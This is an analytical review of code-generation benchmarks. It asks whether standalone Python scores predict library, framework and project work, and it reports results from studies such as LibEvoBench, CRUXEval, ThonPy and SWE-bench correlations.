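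Misra and colleagues also found that models solved about 55 to 65 percent of the problems where a function's behaviour had changed, but only 25 to 50 percent of those that needed a newly added feature. This suggests that not knowing what a library offers causes models more trouble than a change in how a familiar function behaves. However, changes in behaviour were the rarest kind in the benchmark, so their rates are the least certain.

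#### Newer models still have a gap

*LibEvoBench* covers more recent models and 29 library versions. Cipollone and colleagues divided functions into stable ones, whose signatures were the same in every version, and evolving ones, which the developers added, removed or changed. The table below shows the best model from each family and one other OpenAI model. Each score is the average of four measures of whether the model gave the right function name or parameters.

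| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The models answered from memory, without tools or extended reasoning. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning turned on for three models, scores rose, but the gap still widened in the later releases.

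Cipollone and colleagues attribute the gap to models mixing up versions, but part of it could simply be that models have had fewer chances to learn recently added functions, which appear in less published code than those that have existed for ten years. The scoring may also be too strict, because the tasks that ask for a function accept only one name. When Misra and colleagues ran the code instead, GPT-4o solved 49.1 percent of their problems but called all the functions in the reference solution in only 46.5 percent, so some of its correct solutions used different functions.

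Cipollone and colleagues found no measurable benefit from telling a model which library version to use in any model family they tested. This may be partly because stable functions outnumbered evolving ones by about five to one in the code-completion task they used for this comparison, and knowing the version can't help with a function that never changed. A fairer test would use only version-sensitive tasks, like those in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*.

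Python itself also changes. The line `from collections import Mapping` works in Python 3.9 but fails in 3.10, where `Mapping` must be imported from `collections.abc`. Python 3.12 removed the `distutils` module. A standalone benchmark could state a Python version in each prompt and run the tests with it, as *GitChameleon 2.0* does for libraries. This would test whether a model can distinguish between Python versions, but a good result would not show that the model knows which options seaborn replaced.

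### Knowledge of the field

Some libraries are hard to use because they require knowledge of their subject. A programmer who calls a statistics library has to know which test suits the data, and knowing Python's grammar is not enough to choose one.

Benchmarks have covered data science since at least 2023, when DS-1000 appeared. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) notes that DS-1000 and similar library benchmarks require only a few lines of code or at most one function, with no surrounding application.

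In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 2,454 functions from GitHub across six fields. The models solved an average of 82.4 percent of the computation problems, but only 37.5 percent of the operating system problems and 33.1 percent of the cryptography problems.

These differences don't measure skill at using libraries. Many of the functions came from the source code of libraries such as NumPy and pandas, so a model might have to write part of NumPy rather than use it. The models may also have seen more of the computation code in training. Tasks that need knowledge of a field don't always require a third-party package either. For example, one of the networking tasks checks whether an internet address is valid using Python's own `ipaddress` module.

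### Fitting into a framework

A framework adds requirements that no single function can satisfy. In Django, a page that shows an invoice's total needs code in at least two places:

```python
# views.py
def invoice_total(request, number):
    return JsonResponse({"total": find_total(number)})

# urls.py
urlpatterns = [path("invoices/<int:number>/", views.invoice_total)]
```

The first part calculates the answer, with `find_total` standing for the project's own code. The second maps a web address to that function. If the model omits the second part, the function is correct but visitors get a "not found" page. If the model writes `<int:id>` in the address, Django passes an argument called `id`, which the function doesn't accept, and the request fails.

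Python's standard library has a small framework of its own, `unittest`, which runs methods whose names begin with `test` and calls `setUp` before each one. If a programmer names a test method `check_total`, it will never run, and no error will appear. A standalone benchmark could therefore test whether a model can write code for a framework to call, though `unittest` is much smaller than Django.

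#### The same program in 14 frameworks

Vero and colleagues described 28 small server programs, including a calculator and a message board, and asked models to build each in 14 frameworks across six programming languages. The tests send requests to the finished program and check its replies, so the same tests work for every framework. Using the same tasks in every framework avoids a weakness of the comparisons in *CoderEval* and *Code2Bench*, where the tasks with libraries differed from those without.

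The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for about 60 percent of the 392 tasks. Its results varied considerably between frameworks. It did better in popular languages such as Python and JavaScript, and worse with less common or more complex frameworks, such as Actix for Rust and Lumen for PHP. It also did worse with frameworks that spread a program over several files.

A low score for Actix could reflect weak knowledge of Rust rather than of Actix, because the language often changes along with the framework. Go allows a cleaner comparison because `net/http` is in its standard library, while Gin and Fiber are third-party frameworks. Comparing the three on the same 28 programs would come close to the paired experiment that the earlier studies lacked.

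Go's standard library includes `net/http`, so a Go benchmark can exclude third-party libraries and still test realistic web servers. Python's standard library has a simple web server too, but its documentation advises against using it for public websites.

#### Getting the program to start

A web project, unlike a standalone function, usually needs particular packages, settings and startup commands. A mistake in any of them can stop correct code from running.

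*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 224 tasks from open-source projects in 19 frameworks. Each task removes the code behind part of a web service and asks a coding agent to restore it. In 92 of the tasks, the agent also has to set up the environment and get the service to start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, at 63.2 percent, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 50.1 percent and GPT-5 at 49.4 percent.

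On the 92 setup tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the service running about 78 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of those running services passed their tests, so it completed roughly 62 percent of the tasks (0.78 × 0.80). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got the service running in fewer than half of the tasks, but when they did, it passed its tests more than 80 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues conclude that setup is the main bottleneck and hides these models' skill at writing code. That is plausible, but the services that started may have been the easier ones to finish. GPT-5 scored about 50 percent with one harness and below 20 percent with another, so its low scores can't be due only to a lack of framework knowledge.

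The choice of framework can also affect whether a program starts. *RepoGenesis* (2026) found that every service models generated with the Java framework Spring Boot could be deployed, compared with 25 percent each for the Java frameworks Quarkus and Spark. The researchers suggest that Spring Boot's defaults leave less to configure. A service that starts may still give wrong answers, which these figures don't measure.

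*BackendForge* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 56 tasks and found that they got many individual behaviours right but still rarely produced a fully correct service. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. If a service had 20 independent behaviours and a model got each one right 97 percent of the time, all 20 would be right in only about 54 percent of attempts (0.97²⁰). A model can therefore score low on complete services even if it knows the framework's individual functions well.

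## Do standalone scores show an understanding that carries over to libraries?

The case for leaving libraries out depends on two claims: that standalone scores measure how well a model understands the language, and that this understanding supports practical coding. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. A model might write correct Python by recalling similar solutions, or it might understand Python thoroughly and still know too little about Django to use it well.

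### Predicting what code does

To test the claim about understanding, foundational semantics needs a definition that researchers can measure. A reasonable one is the ability to predict what code will do, including code that the model has never seen. Here is a small example, written for illustration:

```python
def f(items):
    other = items
    other.append(4)
    return len(items)
```

The call `f([1, 2, 3])` returns 4, because `other` and `items` are two names for the same list. A model that answers 3 has treated the second line as copying the list. HumanEval might never expose that mistake, because a model that writes its own solution can avoid constructs it doesn't understand.

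CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark, has questions of this kind. The model gets a short Python function and an input, and has to state the exact output.

A model can score differently on writing code and on predicting its output. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used HumanEval to test GPT-4 on both. On a subset of 53 problems, GPT-4 wrote a correct solution in 82.5 percent of attempts. The researchers also gave it reference solutions, with descriptions removed and functions renamed, and asked what the code would return. GPT-4 was right on 73.5 percent of 113 test cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and on 58.4 percent when it didn't. The problems and test cases don't match exactly, so the size of the gap is approximate.

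Output prediction has its own weakness, because it also tests how well a model keeps track of values. A programmer who understands a loop perfectly can still lose track on the twentieth pass. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, such as whether to repeat a loop. Across 14 models, average accuracy fell from 58.5 percent when there was at most one decision to 33.7 percent when there were more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

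### The same score from two different models

A model could also do well on CRUXEval by recalling published answers. To check, Spiess and colleagues took 684 of its functions and generated ten new inputs for each. They also tried a reworded prompt, which told the model to track the type of every value and to consider whether the code would raise an error. These are the results for the three strongest models:

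| Model | Published inputs | New inputs | Functions with every prediction right | Published inputs, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 97.1% |

Memorised answers may not fully explain GPT-5.2's fall from 99.1 to 79.6 percent. With the reworded prompt, GPT-5.2 did just as badly on the published inputs as on the new ones (last column). Renaming the variables in the original functions also cut its score, to 75.8 percent.

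GPT-5.2 therefore scored about 20 points lower after almost any change to the published questions. It may have memorised the exact questions, or it may be sensitive to small changes for some other reason. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, so the models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

Newer models have since replaced all three, but the comparison is still useful for interpreting scores. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had the same result on the published test, but only Gemini 3 Pro kept it when the details changed.

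### Changing the rules of the language

New inputs can show whether a model has memorised answers, but not whether it has merely learned how code usually behaves. To test that, researchers change the rules of the language. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it counts positions from one instead of zero, so `"abc"[1]` is `a` rather than `b`.

GPT-4's score for writing HumanEval solutions fell from 87.4 percent in Python to 68.2 percent in ThonPy, a version of Python whose indexing starts at one instead of zero. Many solutions work with either indexing, so the drop was larger on the 53 problems where the reference solution fails in ThonPy, from 82.5 to 40.5 percent. GPT-4's score for predicting program outputs fell from 73.5 to 24.8 percent.

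GPT-4 mostly understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions, such as which character `"qrstu"[4]` selects, and it answered 90.9 percent of them correctly in ThonPy. But it often failed to apply the rule inside a longer program. GPT-3.5 answered only 25.9 percent of the simple questions correctly, so it may have failed the harder tasks because it never understood the rule.

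This kind of drop doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. A programmer with ten years of Python experience would also make mistakes in ThonPy, at least at first. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could adapt given enough time, but they didn't test anyone.

Their results also contain some support for standalone scores. On the 53 problems, the four models they tested came in the same order under both rules:

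| Model | Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% |
| Claude | 47.6% | 15.7% |
| PaLM-2 | 29.2% | 7.4% |

Wu and colleagues found similar correlations on other tasks and concluded that ordinary test scores remain useful. But the agreement here is weak evidence, because four models whose scores differ this much would probably rank in the same order on many tests.

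#### When minus means plus

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models formal rules for a small C-like language and asked for the final value of every variable in a program. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `5 - 2` gives 7. In another, they replaced the operators and keywords with symbols from a script that models would rarely have seen. Most of the models could match the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation of the rules wasn't the main obstacle.

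The short programs in the table below are adapted from human-written code and have a median length of 19 lines. The long ones come from a random program generator and have a median length of 794 lines.

| Model | Short, usual rules | Short, swapped operators | Short, new symbols | Long, usual rules | Long, swapped operators | Long, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
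| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% | 69% | 39% | 47% |

These figures are for the more detailed of two notations in which the researchers wrote the rules.

QwQ 32B could follow unfamiliar rules when the symbols were new, but it almost always failed when the rules contradicted the usual meanings of `+` and `-`. This is strong evidence that it fell back on those meanings despite its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the claim in the paper's title on the short programs, where changing the operators' meanings barely lowered its score. On the long programs, where it already did worse because of their length, the change lowered its score by another 30 points.

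Random programs of nearly 800 lines are unlike what people write, so the long set tests a model's ability to stay accurate over a long program as much as its understanding. The strictest task in the study was to list every rule that applied and every intermediate value, and a single error counted as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on only 32 percent of the short programs under the usual rules, although it got the final values right for 99 percent.

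#### A simpler question

Some of these failures could come from the amount of output the tasks require. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore used the same language but asked models only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it would break. They made each faulty program by inserting one of five errors, such as a division by zero or a `break` outside a loop, into a working program.

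The tests covered only open models. One of the strongest, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, was right on 98 percent of the short programs under the usual rules, 71 percent with swapped operators and 88 percent with new symbols. On the long programs, the figures were 90, 57 and 57 percent, respectively. The altered rules therefore lowered accuracy even when the answer was only a few words long.

Most of the other models found new symbols harder than swapped operators, whereas Thimmaiah and colleagues found the opposite. The choice of errors may explain the difference. Swapping operators doesn't change the meaning of `break` or `continue`, or the rule against using an undeclared variable, so a model could often spot the error without applying the swap. The new symbols, however, also replaced `break` and `continue`.

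The marking was also strict. In one case, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B recognised that a program took a remainder after division by zero, but it got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Some of the failures therefore reflect a wrong rule number rather than a misunderstanding of the program.

The altered-rule tests support a modest claim about understanding, that some models can work out what unfamiliar code does, at least when the code is short. But ordinary scores don't show which models can. On short programs, QwQ 32B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 98 and 100 percent under the usual rules, but 7, 79 and 98 percent respectively when the operators changed meaning.

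### Knowledge of the language or of its modules

A standalone score can also depend on how well a model knows particular standard modules. In *CodeEval*, Brahman and Mahoor report that scores on modules such as `datetime`, `pathlib` and `logging` ranged from 13 to 99 percent. They suggest that models differ in how well they know specific APIs.

That range compares different models, and its low end is Command-R's 12.8 percent on `datetime`. About three quarters of Command-R's errors were answers with no code, so its score may have little to do with how well it handles dates. The range also omits Command-R's 10 percent on `pathlib` and Command-R-Plus's zeros on all three modules.

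The other 13 models give a more reliable picture. This table compares their scores on four modules with their scores on operator overloading, which is part of the core language:

| Category | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| `random` | 87.3% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| `datetime` | 71.2% | 87.5% | 98.6% |
| `logging` | 61.0% | 75.5% | 89.4% |
| `pathlib` | 56.7% | 75.1% | 86.7% |
| Operator overloading | 54.5% | 71.2% | 82.3% |

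The models did much better with `random` than with `pathlib`, possibly because they were more familiar with it. But they did worst on operator overloading, which needs no module, so some categories may contain harder problems. Adding each module's documentation to the prompt would help separate the two explanations. If `pathlib` scores then rose sharply, it would probably mean that the models hadn't known the API well enough.

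Even a moderate effect could change how models compare. The six categories that rely heavily on standard modules make up about 22 percent of the benchmark. If unfamiliar APIs lowered a model's score by 20 points in those categories, its total would fall by about 4.4 points, which is nearly the whole gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Opus 4.

If the total score partly reflects API knowledge, the claim that it measures foundational semantics is weaker. But the score could then be a better guide to library work, such as using pandas, than a pure test of semantics.

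### What Codex-S learned from standalone functions

Training experiments are another way to study whether skills carry over. If training a model on standalone functions makes it better at using libraries, the two tasks must share some skills.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct standalone functions to produce Codex-S. The largest version solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval on the first attempt, up from 28.8 percent before this training. About 10,000 of the training problems came from programming contests and interview-preparation sites, and about 40,000 came from open-source projects, where the researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of functions while the projects' tests ran.

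Codex-S may have become better at programming. The contest problems exercise algorithmic reasoning, and the functions from real projects require following a description closely. Both skills would be useful well beyond HumanEval.

The training may instead have taught Codex-S what kind of answer HumanEval requires. Chen and colleagues' reason for the experiment supports this explanation. Codex had learned from many kinds of Python files, including classes, scripts and configuration files, and they suspected that the mismatch between this code and HumanEval's problems was lowering its score. They put the new training problems in the same format as HumanEval's prompts.

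The scores for repeated attempts are inconclusive. With 100 attempts per problem, the largest Codex model solved 72.3 percent of HumanEval, compared with 77.5 percent for Codex-S. Codex could therefore already solve most of the problems that Codex-S could, and the extra training mainly made success more likely on any one attempt. This is consistent with a better match to the format. But across all model sizes, the average gain with 100 attempts was 15.1 points, so the smaller models did solve many problems that they previously couldn't.

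Some of Codex-S's training material came from library code, because the recorded functions included calls to libraries that the projects imported. Codex-S therefore doesn't isolate the effect of library-free training either.

In a better experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on standalone problems, a second on library tasks and a third on an equal amount of unrelated material, then give all three the same tests. If the first copy beat the third on library tasks, even when those tasks used a different format from its training problems, general programming skill would be the likely reason. Comparing the second and third copies on standalone problems would show whether training on library tasks also improves standalone performance.

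### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The claim that understanding Python "supports" practical coding can mean three things. Understanding could be sufficient, so that a model that has it will also succeed with libraries. It could be necessary, so that a model without it will fail with them. Or it could be helpful, raising the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

A high standalone score does not guarantee that a model can use libraries correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 90.5 percent on *CodeEval* but solved only about half of the version-specific library problems in *GitChameleon 2.0*. Those problems are harder than ordinary library work, but they still require knowledge that a strong command of Python doesn't supply.

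Research on human programmers helps explain what standalone benchmarks miss. Thayer, Chasins and Ko, in *A Theory of Robust API Knowledge* (2021), divide what a person must know about an API into three parts. The first is concepts from the API's field, such as the difference between two statistical tests. The second is the usual patterns of use, such as writing a Django view and then connecting it to a URL. The third is how the API behaves when it runs, such as when a Django queryset contacts the database. General programming skill helps with all three but doesn't fully supply any of them.

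The theory concerns people, who usually know a programming language before they start on a library. A language model is trained on Python and pandas together, so it might reproduce a common pandas pattern from memory without being able to predict what a slightly unusual loop will do. Skill in the language is a reasonable sign that a person is ready to learn a library, but the link is less certain for models.

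Much library work requires an understanding of basic program semantics, but some library calls do not. A model can write `df.groupby("category")["price"].mean()` from memory with little understanding of how a loop works. To use the result in the rest of a program, the model has to track what each variable holds and which operations change it.

### Why a low score can be more informative

Suppose that a task requires both correct program logic and correct use of an API, and that a model's chances of getting each one right are independent. Its chance of completing the task is then:

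success = logic × API use

A low standalone score narrows the range of possible results on library tasks more than a high score does. A model that gets the logic right 95 percent of the time could succeed on anywhere from 0 to 95 percent of tasks that also require a library, depending on how well it knows the API. If it gets the logic right only 30 percent of the time, it can't do better than 30 percent, even with perfect knowledge of the API.

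The formula also shows why small differences between high scores matter little. With logic at 90 percent and API use at 50 percent, the success rate is 45 percent. Raising logic to 95 percent increases the success rate to only 47.5 percent, while raising API use to 80 percent instead increases it to 72 percent.

In practice, a model can do better with libraries than without them, because a library can handle the difficult part of the logic. That may be one reason Mistral Small did better on the library tasks in *Code2Bench* than on those that allowed only built-ins. A low standalone score therefore predicts poor performance only on tasks that demand the same kind of logic.

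A model can also score low for reasons other than missing skill. Spiess and colleagues tested models on inputs that make a function crash. With the original CRUXEval prompt, which asks for an output and never mentions errors, GPT-5.2 identified the right error in only 14.8 percent of cases. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised the figure to 80.6 percent, so much of the low score came from the model reading the prompt literally rather than from ignorance of Python's exceptions.

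A tester should repeat the test with different wording and a different answer format before treating a low score as proof of a missing skill. If a model still treats `other = items` as making a copy, it will make the same mistake in library code, because assignment works the same way for a pandas table as for a list. Knowing more pandas functions won't correct the mistake.

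## Do rankings on standalone problems predict rankings on practical work?

A standalone benchmark could help someone choose a model even if it leaves out most of what programmers do, as long as models that do better on it also do better at practical work. Published comparisons support this link mainly for models that are far apart in ability. When models are close, standalone rankings often predict practical performance poorly, and benchmarks built from real projects have some of the same problem.

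### Rank correlation

Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Standalone score | Practical score | Standalone rank | Practical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 48% | 1 | 2 |
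| Q | 93% | 55% | 2 | 1 |
| R | 80% | 41% | 3 | 3 |
| S | 60% | 22% | 4 | 4 |
| T | 40% | 10% | 5 | 5 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are n models and no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Only P and Q swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Every model scores much lower on the practical test, but this doesn't affect ρ, which depends only on the models' order.

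The standalone test ranks P and Q in the wrong order, and anyone choosing among these models would be deciding between those two. The correlation is still as high as 0.90 because the test gets easy comparisons right, such as P against T. Without S and T, ρ falls to 0.5, and without R as well it falls to −1. A correlation usually shrinks when the sample covers a narrower range of ability, an effect called range restriction.

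Saturation, where leading models score close to the maximum, narrows the range further. A model that scores 97 percent on HumanEval fails about five of its 164 problems, and the margin of error on that score is about 2.6 percentage points. A two-point lead at that level is a difference of about three problems.

### A shared general factor

Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because both reflect the models' overall ability. Factor analysis, a method from psychology, can estimate how much of the agreement comes from such a common cause. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply it to language models, treating benchmarks as the test questions and models as the people answering them. The analysis then separates the variation shared across benchmarks from the variation specific to each one.

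Much of the variation in models' scores is shared across benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

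Suppose that a standalone benchmark and a practical one correlate at 0.75, and that each correlates at 0.85 with the general factor. The correlation that remains after removing the factor is:

(0.75 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.10

In this case, the standalone benchmark would still separate strong models from weak ones, but a test with no code in it might do so just as well. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different capabilities often agree as closely as benchmarks for the same capability, which is some evidence for this possibility.

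### Standalone tests and project work

One early comparison suggests that HumanEval scores predict performance on practical work. Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *TESTGENEVAL*, asked ten models to write test suites for files from 11 large Python projects and measured coverage, the share of a file's lines that the working tests run. Coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with HumanEval scores.

The ten models' line coverage ranged from 1.2 percent for CodeLlama 7B's tests to 35.2 percent for GPT-4o's. CodeLlama 7B also did very badly on HumanEval, and a model at the bottom of both benchmarks tends to raise the correlation between them. The five best models were within 5.1 points of each other on coverage, so the correlation of 0.86 is weak evidence about their order.

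But general capability doesn't seem to explain the whole result. Jain and colleagues also compared coverage with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found a weaker correlation. Models specialised in code, such as Codestral, wrote better tests than expected from their MMLU scores.

The ranking on practical work also depends on how researchers measure success. GPT-4o ranked first on coverage but sixth on the share of test suites in which every test passed, at 7.5 percent. Codestral had the highest share, at 26.8 percent.

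#### Predicting which models become good agents

A newer study, *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), found much less agreement. It compared the scores of ten base models (language models before the further training that turns them into assistants or agents) with their finished versions' scores on two agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests how well agents resolve issues from real GitHub projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well they work at the command line.

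| Test of the base model | What the model does | ρ with SWE-bench Verified | ρ with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | writes a short function | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| MBPP | writes a short function | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| LiveCodeBench | solves programming-contest problems | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CRUXEval, inputs | finds an input that gives a stated output | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| CRUXEval, outputs | predicts what a function returns | 0.76 | 0.52 |
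| RepoBench | completes code using other files in a project | 0.83 | 0.51 |

With ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be statistically significant. HumanEval's negative correlations are too weak to show that doing well on it makes a model a worse agent, but it was no help in ranking these ten. Only output prediction and RepoBench correlate significantly with SWE-bench Verified, and none of the six tests correlates significantly with Terminal-Bench.

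The researchers suggest that the function-writing tests predicted the SWE-bench Verified ranking less well because their scores were bunched together. MBPP scores ranged only from 67.2 to 86.0 percent, while the finished models ranged from 38.8 to 80.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. But RepoBench predicted the SWE-bench ranking best even though its scores had an even narrower range, from 73.2 to 82.8 percent, so something other than range must also have mattered.

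CRUXEval's short functions have no surrounding project, so its result shows that a test's rankings can agree fairly well with those on real projects even without project context. Fixing a bug may have more in common with predicting what code does than with writing a small function, but ten models are too few to establish that.

These comparisons also use HumanEval scores from base models but agent scores from finished models. Each company trained its base model further in its own way, so part of the disagreement reflects that training rather than the benchmarks. The finished models' HumanEval scores might have matched their agent scores better.

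#### Contest problems and library tasks

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, provides a small comparison between standalone and library tasks. For a study of whether a model's internal states reveal errors in its code, Klassert collected ten answers per problem from four open models. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems use standard Python data structures, and from the library benchmark BigCodeBench. His counts give these success rates:

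| Model | LiveCodeBench, all answers | LiveCodeBench, answers with a program | BigCodeBench, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.5% | 81.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52.7% | 58.4% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.0% | 87.5% | 43.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.1% | 57.4% | 36.2% |

If we count all answers, the top two models swap places between the benchmarks and the others keep theirs, so the rank correlation (ρ) is 0.8. GPT-OSS-20B leads by almost nine points on the contest problems but trails by less than two on the library tasks.

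However, Klassert cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some models reached this limit while still reasoning, before they wrote any code, and nearly half of Nemotron's LiveCodeBench answers contained no usable program. Excluding such answers on both benchmarks moves Nemotron from third to first on LiveCodeBench and lowers ρ to 0.2. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because treating a missing program as a failure penalises long reasoning, while excluding it probably removes many of the hardest problems from a model's record.

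#### Training for one kind of test

Scores on two benchmarks can stop correlating once developers train a model specifically for one of them. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), using models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving SWE-bench-style issues. Because 46 percent of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django's source code, they used the same code to make three new kinds of task: writing a method, completing a half-written one and repairing a broken one.

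The extra training brought little or no improvement on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench. The researchers then trained models on one kind of Django task at a time, and the models improved on that kind but not on the others. The format could explain part of the first result, because the models had learned to work with an agent's tools and the new tasks provided none.

Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large, consistent gap on a benchmark, such as one between a frontier model and a small one, is often reasonable evidence of a difference in ability. They object to treating a small gain on a targeted benchmark the same way. Small gains on HumanEval are especially unreliable evidence because developers have had its problems and format since 2021.

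### Lower scores in the same order

Models usually score lower on realistic tasks than on HumanEval, and it is easy to mistake this for a failure of prediction. For *RealisticCodeBench*, the set of tasks based on published ChatGPT and Copilot code, Yu and colleagues compared 12 models' scores with their HumanEval results. Eight followed a roughly straight line, with higher scores on one test going with higher scores on the other. The researchers singled out the other four as mismatched:

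| Model | HumanEval | *RealisticCodeBench*, Python | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 82.3% | 54.0% | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 78.6% | 45.2% | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 44.9% | 27.7 |
| Phi-3 | 61.0% | 42.7% | 18.3 |

All four models scored much lower on *RealisticCodeBench* than on HumanEval, but they stayed in the same order. HumanEval was less good at predicting the gaps between them. DeepSeek-Coder led Llama 3.1 by six points on HumanEval, but by only one problem out of 361 on *RealisticCodeBench*.

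The uneven drops in score matter more in comparisons with the other eight models. CodeLlama-7B, which followed the general trend, beat Phi-3 on the realistic tasks by 43.2 to 42.7 percent. Phi-3 was probably ahead on HumanEval, though, because its score there was unusually high for a model with that result.

Yu and colleagues suggest that some models had adapted too closely to HumanEval-style problems, or had seen the problems in training. They cite OpenAI, which reported that a quarter of HumanEval had leaked into its training data. The realistic tasks are also harder. The researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some long answers, since the reference solutions average 42 lines.

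Some of the realistic tasks use third-party data structures such as pandas tables, so unfamiliar libraries could also have contributed to the falls. The overall scores don't separate this from the other causes.

Models with similar scores can also swap ranks when only the programming language changes. GPT-4.1 scored 5.3 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the Python tasks but 2.6 points lower on the Java tasks.

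### A large fall without any libraries

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97 percent on HumanEval but 40.1 percent on the *Code2Bench* problems that need only Python's built-ins. Neither set requires third-party libraries or project context, so these can't explain the 57-point gap. A similar gap between HumanEval and a library benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that libraries caused it.

The new problems are harder than HumanEval's by at least two measures. HumanEval's solutions average 7.3 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 2.8, while the original functions behind the new problems are nearly three times as long and almost twice as complex. Complexity alone can't explain the fall, because Claude did no better on the *Code2Bench* library tasks, which are slightly less complex than HumanEval's.

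The tests are also much stricter, with about 500 cases per problem instead of about eight. Zhang and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of Claude's answers passed at least 98 percent of the cases but not all of them. Counting these answers as correct would raise Claude's score to about 49 percent, still 48 points below its HumanEval score.

A small set of tests could miss worse errors too. A function that is wrong for 10 percent of inputs has a 43 percent chance of passing eight randomly chosen tests (0.9⁸). HumanEval's tests are hand-picked, often to catch special cases, so the real chance would differ. Testing the *Code2Bench* answers the way HumanEval does would show how much of the fall comes from stricter tests.

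Zhang and colleagues emphasise contamination most as an explanation for the fall in scores, because only HumanEval is old enough to have been in the models' training data. This is plausible, but HumanEval's problems also differ from the newer ones in length and in how thoroughly they are tested. A set of new problems as short and as lightly tested as HumanEval's would isolate the effect of age. If Claude scored 95 percent on that set, memorised answers could explain very little of the fall.

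Some failures may also come from descriptions that don't mention edge cases. A model could write a sensible function and fail because the original function treats an empty string differently.

### Passing tests and being useful

Even a perfect prediction of test results would not show whether programmers benefit. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers to assess five models' answers to HumanEval problems. They rated how useful each answer would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

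Passing the tests correlated with usefulness at 0.62. The programmers rated 75 of the 77 answers that passed as at least somewhat useful, but they also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42 percent) as at least somewhat useful. One failing answer miscounted the odd and even digits of negative numbers, which a programmer could fix with a call to `abs()`. Usefulness correlated much more strongly with the expected effort of fixing the code, at 0.94.

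The researchers deliberately included many answers that passed the tests but didn't resemble the reference solution, or resembled it but failed the tests, so the correlation might not be 0.62 in an ordinary sample. The ratings were also for individual answers, so they don't show whether ranking the five models by usefulness would change their order.

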